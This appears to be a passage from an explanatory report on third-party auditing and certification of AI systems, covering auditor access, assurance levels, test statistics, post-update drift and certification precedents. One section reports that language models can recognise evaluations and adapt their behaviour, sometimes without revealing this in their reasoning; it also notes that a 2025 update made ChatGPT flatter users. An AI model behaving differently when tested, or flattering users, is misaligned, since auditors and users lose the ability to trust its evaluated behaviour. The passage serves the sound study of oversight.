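An auditor who can retrain the model can also look for abilities that the developer has suppressed but not removed. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but a little further training on harmful examples can undo almost all of that safety training. A model that refuses every dangerous request in a black-box test may still be dangerous if somebody steals it or if the developer lets customers retrain it.

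Studying a model's internals can sometimes provide evidence that a problem is absent, whereas black-box tests can only fail to find it. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might pander to users' politics. If nobody can tell from the model's internal activity whether a user is conservative or liberal, the model can hardly be adjusting its answers to the user's politics. In theory, the same test would work for gender in the hiring tool. But CVs are full of clues such as names and hobbies, so an auditor would probably find that the model represents gender, which wouldn't show whether the model uses it to rank people.

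Companies worry that deeper access will lead to leaks. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run white-box tests remotely without being able to copy the weights, or work at the company's offices under strict contracts. Auditors could also develop their tests on a mock version of the model before the company runs them on the real one. On-site inspection has a precedent in the nuclear industry, where the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors.

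### Records and people

Knowing who labelled the hiring tool's training data can help an auditor decide which biases to look for. If the labellers all came from one country, for example, an auditor who saw only the tool's outputs might never think to check for the biases this could cause. Internal test results also help, because auditors can then spend their time on what the company hasn't tested.

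Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that "these auditors need access to people, primarily." He said an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none.

Kim and colleagues tested what interviews can uncover. They built a prototype for third-party assurance with four parts: a chart of who is responsible for what, interview questions for each role, a grading scheme and a template for the final report. The roles run from the leaders who commission a system to the people it affects. The questions cover the system from the decision to build it to monitoring after release. For each topic, the assessor separately grades the process and its outcome as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading.

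The researchers tried the prototype on two systems, interviewing 11 people for an hour or two each. Four had worked on a tool that labelled business documents at a large private firm, which had already retired it. The other seven worked on or used a system for allocating housing assistance at a public agency, which was still testing it.

The interviews revealed problems that tests of the models would have missed. One of the two teams hadn't properly consulted the staff who were supposed to use its system, and a designer said they had built "something that no one was asking for". Managers at the private firm had pushed for the document tool because they wanted to show that the business was doing something with AI, despite little evidence that the tool would work. At the housing agency, a user wanted to know how the system affected people but had no way to find out.

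Kim and colleagues then gave six experts a ten-minute presentation of the prototype and asked for their views. Most found it comprehensive and expected it to be usable, though some worried that different assessors would reach different judgements. One expert couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to a third-party assessment.

This is encouraging evidence that structured interviews find real problems, but not that they make systems safer. The researchers tested their own design, found the experts partly through their professional contacts, and didn't interview anybody who needed housing. They also didn't collect the systems' data, performance results or documents, although the prototype tells assessors to do so. The lowest of its four overall grades is "inadequate access to perform the evaluation", which arguably describes both trials. PwC, an accounting firm that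 could profit from a market for AI assurance, sponsored the university centre that helped fund the work.

### What AI companies allow now

Outside evaluators have much more access today than they did when Casper and colleagues wrote. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a trial assessment of the risk from AI agents working inside the companies, which the evaluation nonprofit METR published as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. METR said the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted a removal.

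METR has reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports, including the company's argument about the danger of a model automating AI research (METR, 2026). For that review, METR lists evidence that the public couldn't see: five passages missing from the published report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. A review like this can find gaps in a company's argument, but the reviewer depends heavily on the company's answers.

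In September 2026, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* argued that evaluators need to work inside companies. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, points out that the model behind the Hugging Face break-in caused trouble much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every place where staff use a model. Apollo Research sells this kind of work, but the break-in supports its argument.

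Two companies have since given evaluators inside access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was starting to receive "employee-like access" and would publish its results. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside OpenAI.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which the nonprofit research lab's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can also read the models' raw reasoning, selected internal tests and many records of past training and test runs. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI can remove non-public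 information from the public report, which can't include results about internal-only models. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the full version. Transluce is taking no payment for the pilot.

OpenAI's chief executive had promised "employee-like access" in September, but critics pointed out that outside assessors got less. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo Research's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could easily deter someone with bad news. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others,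 that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

The assessors can at least tell the public what they couldn't see. Transluce will list what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that Apollo Research has a similar right to explain the limits of its work. Such disclosure gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse requests casually. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should also count an unjustified refusal against the company, as financial auditors do.

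### Four levels of assurance

A certificate should show whether it is based on three weeks of testing or three years inside a company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose, designed for companies that build the most capable models. The costs are their very rough estimates, and the last column gives their view in January 2026.

| Level | Duration | Estimated cost | When feasible |
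|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, if major investment began soon |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, on the same condition |

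At AAL-1, auditors examine one system. They can query several versions of it, read its reasoning and turn off some of its safety filters. They also see a few internal documents and interview key staff, but they largely take the company's statements at face value. They could report, for example, that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. They could easily miss abilities that are hard to bring out, and would not detect a model that the company hadn't mentioned.

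At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They get some access to the model's internals and can remove all its safeguards. They read samples of training logs, records of past incidents and records of how the company made decisions. They also interview staff across the company and repeat some of its internal tests. This can reveal that the company was sloppy or published only its best results. Auditors still have to trust that their samples are typical and that nobody is deceiving them. They might conclude that they reproduced the company's tests and that it followed its own rules for a particular release.

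An engineering manager at the hiring tool's vendor who had started skipping bias tests for minor releases could probably pass an AAL-1 audit with a good policy document. At AAL-2, the auditors would compare the policy with the release records and ask the engineers what they really do.

At AAL-3, auditors can examine any system or decision at the company and have full access to all its models. They stay for years, watch major decisions as they happen, and can read internal messages about safety. They also track the company's use of computing power. If its chips can do 100 units of work a month and its records account for only 80, the auditors can ask whether the other 20 went into training a secret model. This monitoring could let them rule out hidden training runs above an agreed size, but they have to trust that it works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent.

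AAL-4 is for cases where auditors assume that a company or country will try hard to cheat. Several independent teams make unannounced inspections, and specialists take chips apart to look for tampering. Employees can earn rewards for reporting hidden computing power. Auditors could tell whether a company had kept to agreed restrictions, even if it had tried to deceive them. Only a completely new trick or an unknown flaw in well-tested cryptography should let a violation go undetected. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an agreement between the United States and China might need this level.

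At the higher levels, auditors also examine more of the company, because accurate findings about one part of it can still give a wrong picture of the overall risk. The company may have a more dangerous model outside the audit, combine components that are safe separately into an unsafe system, or secure its public product well but its model weights poorly.

By these standards, current practice seems to fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2. Transluce's pilot is as short as an AAL-1 audit, but it has more access to internal tests and past records. Apollo Research's work is closer to AAL-2, with six people inside OpenAI for four months examining training, testing and internal use. METR's access at Anthropic may be deeper, depending on what "employee-like" means. OpenAI's assessors all have far less freedom than AAL-3 requires.

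### How many clean tests are enough?

Suppose an auditor has excellent access, runs 1,000 realistic tests and finds no serious failure. The true failure rate could still be well above zero. If a system fails in a share *p* of uses, the chance that *n* independent tests all come out clean is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

After *n* tests with no failures, the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate *p* is below about 3/*n*. This is because, when *p* is small, a failure rate of 3/*n* would give only about a 5% chance of *n* clean tests. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

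| Clean tests | Failure rate is probably below | Failures a day this would allow, at 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 30,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

To support a claim that a system fails less than once in 100,000 uses, an auditor needs about 300,000 tests with no failures. A system with 10 million uses a day could meet that standard and still fail almost 100 times a day. The real number might be much lower, or even zero, but the tests couldn't show that. Whether almost 100 failures a day is acceptable depends on how much harm each one does, and dangerous medical advice does far more than a clumsy sentence.

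Good systems can also fail this requirement. Suppose a system's true failure rate is one in 200,000 uses, half the rate the standard allows. In 300,000 tests it would fail 1.5 times on average and have only a 22% chance of no failures. The auditor could allow one failure, but would then need about 474,000 tests to support the same claim.

All this assumes that the tests are independent, that they resemble real use, and that the auditor recognises every failure. Slight variations on the same 50 questions aren't independent tests. Checking 300,000 answers at one minute each would take a person 5,000 hours. Software can check them faster, but if it catches only 80% of failures, the auditor needs 375,000 tests instead of 300,000.

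The more than 900 tests behind KPMG's certificate therefore can't support a claim about very rare failures. They weren't meant to, since many such tests are deliberate attacks, and a good attack can take minutes to find a weakness that random testing would miss for years. But an auditor can't easily turn attack results into a failure rate, because nobody knows how often real users will try something similar or how much cleverer they will be.

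Real use produces evidence far faster than testing. A system used 10 million times a day reaches 300,000 uses in about 43 minutes. But any failures in that time happen to real people, who may not notice or report them. For the most serious harms, an auditor has to combine tests with evidence about safeguards, such as whether a person must approve an action before the system carries it out.

### When a model recognises the test

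The calculation also assumes that a system behaves the same way in tests as in real use. This assumption is reasonable for a simple ranking program, but less so for a capable language model, which can sometimes detect when it is being tested.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell which of 746 records came from tests and which came from real use. Given one random record of each kind, the weakest models would rate the test record as more likely to be a test about 76% of the time and the strongest about 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. In each family of private models, newer versions did better than older ones, and companies have released more capable models since.

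This measured whether models can recognise a test when asked. It doesn't show how often they consider the question unprompted, or whether they then behave differently. Some evidence suggests that they do adapt to their audience. Krywko reports that Transluce gave models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but models tended to be more cautious with people who seemed to work at AI companies. Older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, so auditors can't rely on reading the reasoning to detect this recognition.

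If a model recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in them, only 60,000 of 300,000 clean tests would provide information about its normal behaviour. The auditor could then certify only that the failure rate is at most 1 in 20,000, rather than 1 in 100,000. At 10 million uses a day, that would allow up to 500 failures a day instead of 100. Even this limit is optimistic, because the tests the model failed to recognise may not be typical of real use.

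This undermines one of the main arguments for black-box audits. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* describes their results as guaranteed to match how a system would behave in practice, but that guarantee doesn't hold if the system can tell when it is being audited.

Chiodo wants auditors to sample what a model does when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling ordinary use doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. Both seem right. Records of real use are the best evidence about common failures, but auditors still need tests to find out whether a model would help with a biological weapon, or pose similar dangers, before it does. A certificate should state how the auditor checked whether the model recognised that it was being tested. White-box access may help with this check, since researchers have found signs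 of test recognition in models' internal activity and have changed models' behaviour by altering those signals.

### Is the audited model the one in use?

A company could also submit one model for the audit and give customers another, whether to cheat or to save money by switching to a cheaper model later. Ordinary testing is a poor way to catch a swap because two models can give similar answers to most questions. At AAL-2, auditors would compare statistical patterns in the two models' answers, which makes a swap harder to hide but doesn't prove that the models are the same.

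Beresford (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, proposes a stronger check using a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a computer that protects data and programs even from the computer's owner. For the hiring tool, it might work like this:

1. The vendor loads its model into the sealed environment, and the auditor loads the tests. Neither has to hand its files to the other.
2. The hardware calculates a fingerprint of the model, a short code that would change if anybody altered a single weight.
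3. The hardware runs the tests and signs a statement that links the fingerprint to the results. A public registry publishes it.
4. When an employer later uses the tool, the vendor's hardware signs the fingerprint of the model that is answering. The employer's software checks that it matches the registry.

A vendor could also supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically, without revealing the weights, that it ran a particular model. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) says such proofs offer strong guarantees, but producing one takes far more computing than running the model. It also reviews narrower methods. One is to have the provider return some of the model's internal values with each answer, which can expose a cheaper substitute. Another is to hide a pattern in the data a customer sends for retraining and later check whether the model learned it. This catches a provider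 who skipped the retraining completely, but not one who did only part of it.

These tools are less mature than ordinary testing. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried mutually protected tests on sealed hardware, but only with small systems that weren't in commercial use. Users also have to trust the chip's maker and that nobody has found a way into the sealed environment.

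A matching fingerprint proves only that the model is the same. A vendor can change how the tool behaves by changing the instructions, filters or other software around the model, and the fingerprint will still match unless it covers those too.

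## How long does a certificate stay true when the system keeps changing?

A matching fingerprint can show that customers are using the audited model today, but they may be using a different one next month. Brundage and colleagues think parts of an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks.

### What changes after the audit

The most obvious source of drift is a new version of the model. In April 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, then withdrew the update within days because it made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily.

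A system can also change while its model stays the same, if somebody rewrites its instructions or gives it new tools. In May 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot, started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said somebody had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation.

A system's performance can change even when nobody changes the software. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a tool that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The pandemic had changed the hospital's mix of patients, and the tool was raising false alarms. A recession could affect the hiring tool similarly if it brought in applicants with far more experience than those in the audit.

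People also put systems to uses that nobody assessed. In November 2025, a federal judge in Chicago noted that an immigration agent had given ChatGPT a brief description of an encounter and several images, and asked it to write the narrative for a report. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper, gives the example of an employer that provides all its staff with a general-purpose assistant, which some people in the HR department start using to summarise and compare candidates' CVs. The employer then has something close to a hiring tool, although it never bought one.

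A certifier can't count on the vendor to report all these changes. The vendor knows when it releases a new version, but the employer may be the only one who knows that it has changed the settings or found a new use for the system. A change in the applicants may go unnoticed until someone checks the figures.

### Version 1 and version 8

Suppose the hiring tool's vendor releases an update every six weeks. It will release eight or nine versions between annual audits and about two between quarterly ones. If an auditor certifies version 1, customers will be using version 8 42 weeks later.

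Suppose also that each update has the same independent chance *r* of making a certified finding false, and that nobody notices and repairs the damage. The chance that the finding is still true after *k* updates is:

(1 − *r*)ᵏ

| Chance that one update makes the finding false | Still true after two updates | Still true after seven updates |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 96% | 87% |
| 5% | 90% | 70% |
| 10% | 81% | 48% |

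These values of *r* are invented, and a real vendor's *r* would depend on what it changes and how well it tests. But even a fairly careful vendor, with a 5% risk per update, would have a 30% chance of selling a version 8 that no longer meets the standard.

More frequent audits also shorten the time a fault lasts. If a harmful change is equally likely to happen at any point between audits, it will last about 26 weeks on average before an annual audit and six and a half weeks before a quarterly one. In that time, a tool that ranks 1,000 applicants a week would rank about 26,000 people under annual audits and 6,500 under quarterly ones.

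Small changes can also add up. Suppose version 1 finds suitable men one percentage point more often than suitable women, and each update widens the gap by 0.7 points. Version 7 would exceed the certificate's five-point limit. A vendor that compares each version only with the previous one could easily miss this, so it should also compare each one with the version the auditor certified.

A customer using version 8 can still learn from a certificate for version 1 that the vendor built a tool that met the standard and let an auditor check it. If the auditor also confirmed that the vendor tests every release for bias, that finding will probably last longer than the measured gap, because companies tend to change their procedures less often than their software. But the certificate doesn't show how version 8 treats applicants, and the customer may not realise this if it names the product without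 a version number.

### Keeping a certificate up to date

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check each part of a company as often as that part changes. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident would trigger its own review, and software would continuously monitor how the system behaves and how people use it. Certifiers could also set findings to expire automatically, or learn about problems from incident reports.

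| Remedy | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic audits | Neglected procedures, and changes that nobody reported | Harm that starts and ends between audits |
| Retesting after a change | Faults in the updates that a vendor reports | Changes that nobody reports, and changes in users or data |
| Continuous automated monitoring | Sudden shifts in whatever the software measures | Slow shifts, and anything the software doesn't measure |
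| Findings that lapse | Known breaches of a stated assumption, such as a different model version | Assumptions that nobody wrote down |
| Incident reporting | Harm that nobody thought to test for | Harm that nobody notices or reports |

Periodic audits can be years apart. In the EU, some high-risk AI systems need a certificate from a **notified body**, a government-designated outside assessor. Under Article 44 of the AI Act, these certificates can last up to four years for the uses listed in Annex III, and up to five for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. In four years, a vendor that updates its product every six weeks will release about 35 versions. If a notified body finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate unless the provider fixes the problem in time. The hiring tool's vendor can assess itself,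 so it has no such certificate.

Retesting after each change is faster, but somebody has to decide which changes matter. A new model probably should trigger an audit, while a corrected spelling mistake in a menu shouldn't. Brundage and colleagues say there is no consensus yet on what should trigger recertification, such as how much a model's abilities have to change. They want companies to warn auditors about upcoming changes, which works only if the company recognises an important change and is willing to report it.

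Their proposal to let findings lapse reduces this dependence on the company's judgement. Each certificate would list the conditions behind it, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers get access. If one of these changed in a way that mattered, the certifier would automatically flag or downgrade the certificate until someone reviewed it. Aviation already has a version of this rule. An organisation that changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements has to apply to amend its approval.

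For the hiring tool, the certificate might state that a person reads every rejected CV. If an employer started rejecting low-ranked applicants automatically, the certificate would no longer cover that employer's use. The certifier would need a way to find out, perhaps from a setting that the software reports.

Very strict conditions would make such a certificate useless. Suppose any new version suspends the certificate until an auditor retests the tool, which takes four weeks. A tool that changes every six weeks would be certified for only two weeks in six. If retesting took six weeks or more, the tool would never regain its certificate. The vendor might respond by delaying updates, including ones that fix security flaws. So certifiers probably have to allow some changes in advance and require full retesting only for the rest.

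Incident reports can reveal problems that auditors did not anticipate. Drug regulators collect reports of side effects because a trial can miss a rare reaction that appears once millions of people take the drug. Papakonstantinou and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database, a voluntary collection of reports, has neither the authority nor the coverage to do the same for AI. A reporting system would also catch a wrong drug dose more easily than an unfair rejection, because applicants seldom learn that they were rejected unfairly.

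### Which changes need a new assessment?

The AI Act calls a change a **substantial modification** if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements or changes the purpose the provider assessed it for. Recital 128, an explanatory passage in the Act, says such a system should count as new and go through a new conformity assessment. If an employer makes the change, the employer can legally become the system's provider and take on the provider's duties.

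CERRE tests this rule on an invented retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer later uses the tool to choose existing staff for promotion, feeds it their performance reviews, and adds a feature that judges people from video recordings. This is likely to be a substantial modification. Smaller changes are harder to classify:

- The retailer uses the tool for all its vacancies instead of only entry-level ones.
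- It retrains the model on the past year's applications, which slightly shifts the tool's accuracy for different groups.
- It changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings that the vendor provides.
- The vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer one that is significantly better or worse at predicting who will do well.

How long a certificate stays true depends heavily on which changes the vendor anticipated in the original assessment. CERRE points out that this gives vendors a strategic choice between a broad initial assessment, which covers many later changes, and a narrow one, which requires more frequent reassessment. For a hiring tool, the vendor carries out the assessment and makes the first judgement on whether a change falls outside it, so a vendor under pressure to release an update has a reason to call it routine.

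CERRE wants the Commission to publish criteria and lists of examples, with numerical thresholds where feasible. Its paper belongs to a series that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, among others, though CERRE says these companies aren't responsible for its contents. The proposal still seems sensible, because a vendor can dispute the meaning of "substantial" much more easily than a five-point limit.

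A vendor doesn't necessarily have to repeat the whole assessment after a substantial modification. According to CERRE, the EU's general guide to product rules says manufacturers needn't repeat tests on anything the change didn't affect. If the vendor of the hiring tool added video analysis, it would have to test that feature for bias but could probably keep its old evidence on other features, such as how the tool stores CVs.

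The rule on modifications doesn't help if the applicants change and the software stays the same. The Act deals with this through post-market monitoring, which means collecting evidence about a product after it goes on sale. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime to check whether it still meets the requirements. Providers do this monitoring themselves, partly with data from the organisations that use their systems. The Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plans, and the high-risk rules will apply to hiring tools from December 2027, according to the law firm Arthur Cox.

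### Approving changes in advance

The United States has a more developed method for AI in medical devices. McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains that manufacturers normally need to make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) each time they significantly modify a device. They can avoid this for changes covered by a **predetermined change control plan**, which the FDA reviews together with the original device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, how the company will develop, test and introduce them, and their expected effects.

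A similar plan for the hiring tool might work like this:

1. The vendor states that it will retrain the model every six weeks on recent applications for the same kinds of job. It won't add new types of data or new features.
2. Before each release, it runs the new version and the certified version on the same test applications, some of which the certifier keeps secret and replaces regularly.
3. It releases the new version only if detection rates for men and women are within five points of each other, and neither rate has fallen by more than two points since the certified version.
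4. If a version fails, the vendor keeps the old one in use and tells the certifier.
5. Any change outside the plan, such as analysing video, needs a new assessment.

With this plan, the customer using version 8 would have evidence about version 8. That evidence would be weaker than a fresh audit because the vendor runs the tests, but much better than a certificate for version 1 alone.

The AI Act allows something similar for systems that keep learning after release. Under Article 43, changes that the provider planned in advance and documented don't count as a substantial modification. The main difference is that the FDA reviews the plan before the device goes on sale, whereas nobody outside the company has to approve the equivalent document for a hiring tool in Europe.

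Even a good plan covers only the system it was written for. In another of CERRE's invented examples, a hospital uses several AI systems from different vendors. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery. Another monitors patients on the ward afterwards and raises the alarm sooner for those the first system rated high-risk. The first vendor retrains its system on newer data, following its plan exactly, and the system becomes more accurate for elderly patients. But if it now gives some patients a lower rating, the ward system will wait longer before raising the alarm for them, and nobody has tested whether that delay is safe.

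The hospital's patients may be in more danger even if neither vendor has made a substantial modification. The monitoring rules in Article 72 require providers to analyse how their system interacts with other AI systems "where relevant", but the first vendor can only do this if it knows what the hospital has connected to its product. The hospital is better placed to test the whole chain, so a certificate for the chain might have to go to the hospital instead of the vendors.

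### Why monitoring is hard

The US standards agency NIST has collected the practical difficulties of monitoring in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-4). The report draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It describes what practitioners find difficult but doesn't measure how often monitoring fails.

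People often don't know the right answer to compare a system's output with, or learn it too late. This is a serious problem for the hiring tool. To calculate its detection rate, an employer would need to know how many suitable people the tool rejected, but the employer finds out how well people work only if it hires them. It therefore can't monitor the figure on the certificate from ordinary use alone. It would also have to pay someone to review a sample of rejected applicants, or interview some of them anyway.

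The employer could monitor how often the tool shortlists women, which needs no judgement about who is suitable. Suppose the rate was 40% at the time of the audit and 500 women apply each week. To avoid constant false alarms, the software ignores any fall of less than three standard errors, a measure of how much the rate varies by chance. A fall of *d* in the true rate will then typically set off the alarm after about this many applications from women:

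9 × 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ *d*²

Detecting a fall of five percentage points takes 864 applications, or about 12 days. Detecting a fall of one point takes 21,600 applications, or about 43 weeks, during which the vendor will have released seven more versions. So this kind of monitoring is good at catching a botched update but not slow drift. An alarm also doesn't identify the cause. The tool may have become less fair, or the employer may have advertised in a different place and attracted less experienced women.

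Rao and colleagues also list setting baselines as a gap in current practice. Without a baseline, nobody can tell how far a system has drifted. The records needed may be scattered across several companies. A model's developer often can't see what customers do with it, and the customers can't see inside the model. Some employees use AI through personal accounts, which their employer can't monitor.

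More monitoring can conflict with privacy. To check for bias, the hiring tool's vendor has to know which applicants are women and which are disabled, and many applicants would rather not disclose a disability. Detailed conversation logs are even more sensitive. A certifier could ask for totals instead of individual records, but totals can hide a problem that affects a small group.

Companies may also lack a reason to look for drift. Workshop participants complained that monitoring is expensive, qualified staff are hard to find, and companies have little incentive to report incidents. A vendor that doesn't look for drift avoids having to fix it. A certifier could remove this advantage by making monitoring a condition of the certificate and treating missing data as a failure.

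Even then, monitoring detects drift only in what it measures. Participants in the workshops mentioned the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data is easy to get, and Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become unreliable once people are under pressure to improve it. If the vendor has to keep the gap between men and women below five points, it could do so by having the tool rate fewer men as suitable. It may also check that gap every day and never notice that the tool has started to rank older applicants lower.

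OpenAI's testing had a similar gap before its April 2025 update, as the company had no test for flattery. The standard tests and a trial with a small group of users gave good results. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

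## What has certification achieved in other industries, and do people respond to AI labels?

AI certificates are too new for anyone to know whether they prevent harm, but other industries have used certification for decades. The results that researchers have measured vary widely. Factories in India polluted less after a reform made their auditors more honest. On the early web, sites with a well-known privacy seal were less trustworthy than sites without one.

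### Honest auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from a randomised experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an Indian state, and reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Many highly polluting factories in Gujarat must submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. The factory chose and paid the auditor.

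This system had strict rules. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, couldn't audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. But factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

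The researchers randomly put about half of 473 factories under a new system for two years. It differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers picked each factory's auditor at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within a couple of weeks.
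- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

To measure how honest auditors were under the old system, the engineers visited some of the other factories without warning the auditors. They found about 56% of readings within the legal limit, while the auditors had reported about 85%. So roughly 29% of the auditors' readings were false passes. Many of these were just under the limit, which was less likely to attract attention than a very low reading.

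Under the new system, false passes fell by about 80%, to around 5% of readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution where the new rules applied, which suggests that the old system's main problem was its incentives. Higher pay alone probably doesn't explain the improvement, because fees rose by about 21,000 rupees, while doing the work properly cost about 26,000 more than skipping it.

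Factories under the new system also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at factories under the old system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network to which the four economists belong, puts the reduction at 28%. Almost all of the reduction was in water pollution. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because a few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for much of it. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, their estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

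The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The dirtiest factories cut their pollution, while those slightly over the limit mostly carried on as before. This is probably because an honest audit changed a factory's behaviour only when it was likely to lead to a severe penalty. When a factory exceeded the limit by less than half, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases. For factories at more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%.

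Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each part of the reform contributed, because they introduced most of it as a package. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, so the bonus probably helped. They warn that the effect could fade over time, for example if the engineers started colluding with the auditors. They roughly estimate costs of $1,300 per factory and benefits of $7,300. Gujarat adopted random assignment statewide in 2015, and software now chooses the auditors.

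### Why bad websites wanted the seal

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, studied about half a million popular websites. Some displayed a seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known certifier of online privacy, or from its competitor BBBOnLine. He judged the sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company on whose advisory board he sat. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a different email address and counted the junk mail that arrived. It also installed the programs each site offered and looked for spyware.

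| | Trustworthy sites | Untrustworthy sites | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |

A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. About 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy ones, so a visitor who knew these figures should have become more suspicious on seeing it. The pattern remained when Edelman accounted for the sites' popularity, and when he looked only at sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms.

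A careless firm could get TRUSTe's seal without doing a careful firm's work, the same weakness that makes the certificate useless in the lemons example. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' assessments of themselves, and the sites it certified paid its fees. It had reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years. None of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 led it to require a change from a member. Dubious sites also had more to gain from the seal than famous sites that people already trusted.

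Some of the gap arises because visitors mistook the seal for a sign of general decency, which TRUSTe didn't check. Its privacy rules set no limit on how many emails a site could send and didn't ban bundled spyware. One certified site promised users free gifts and had a privacy policy that allowed it to share their addresses. Testers who gave it an email address received 485 messages a week.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the findings, replying that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful applicant had to change something before it was certified. Both sides could be right, because Edelman measured which sites had the seal, not how certification had changed them, and a bad site can improve and still be worse than average.

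The certifier seems to have drifted as well. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy by the ratings Edelman used, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. He had no ratings from the earlier years, so he applied recent ones to the old membership lists. Reputable companies had founded TRUSTe, and their reputation made the seal valuable. Less reputable sites could then benefit from it for years, because users were slow to notice that the membership had changed.

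BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail, and Edelman treats it as a modest success, but the evidence is thin. With only three untrustworthy sites among 287, its better record could be chance, and his estimate for sites with downloads or sign-up forms suggests a worse record. The closer checks also kept the programme small. It had a backlog of applicants, had issued only 631 certificates, and later closed to new applicants. An AI certifier that examines every product properly may have the same difficulty competing with one that doesn't.

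### Two disasters after certification

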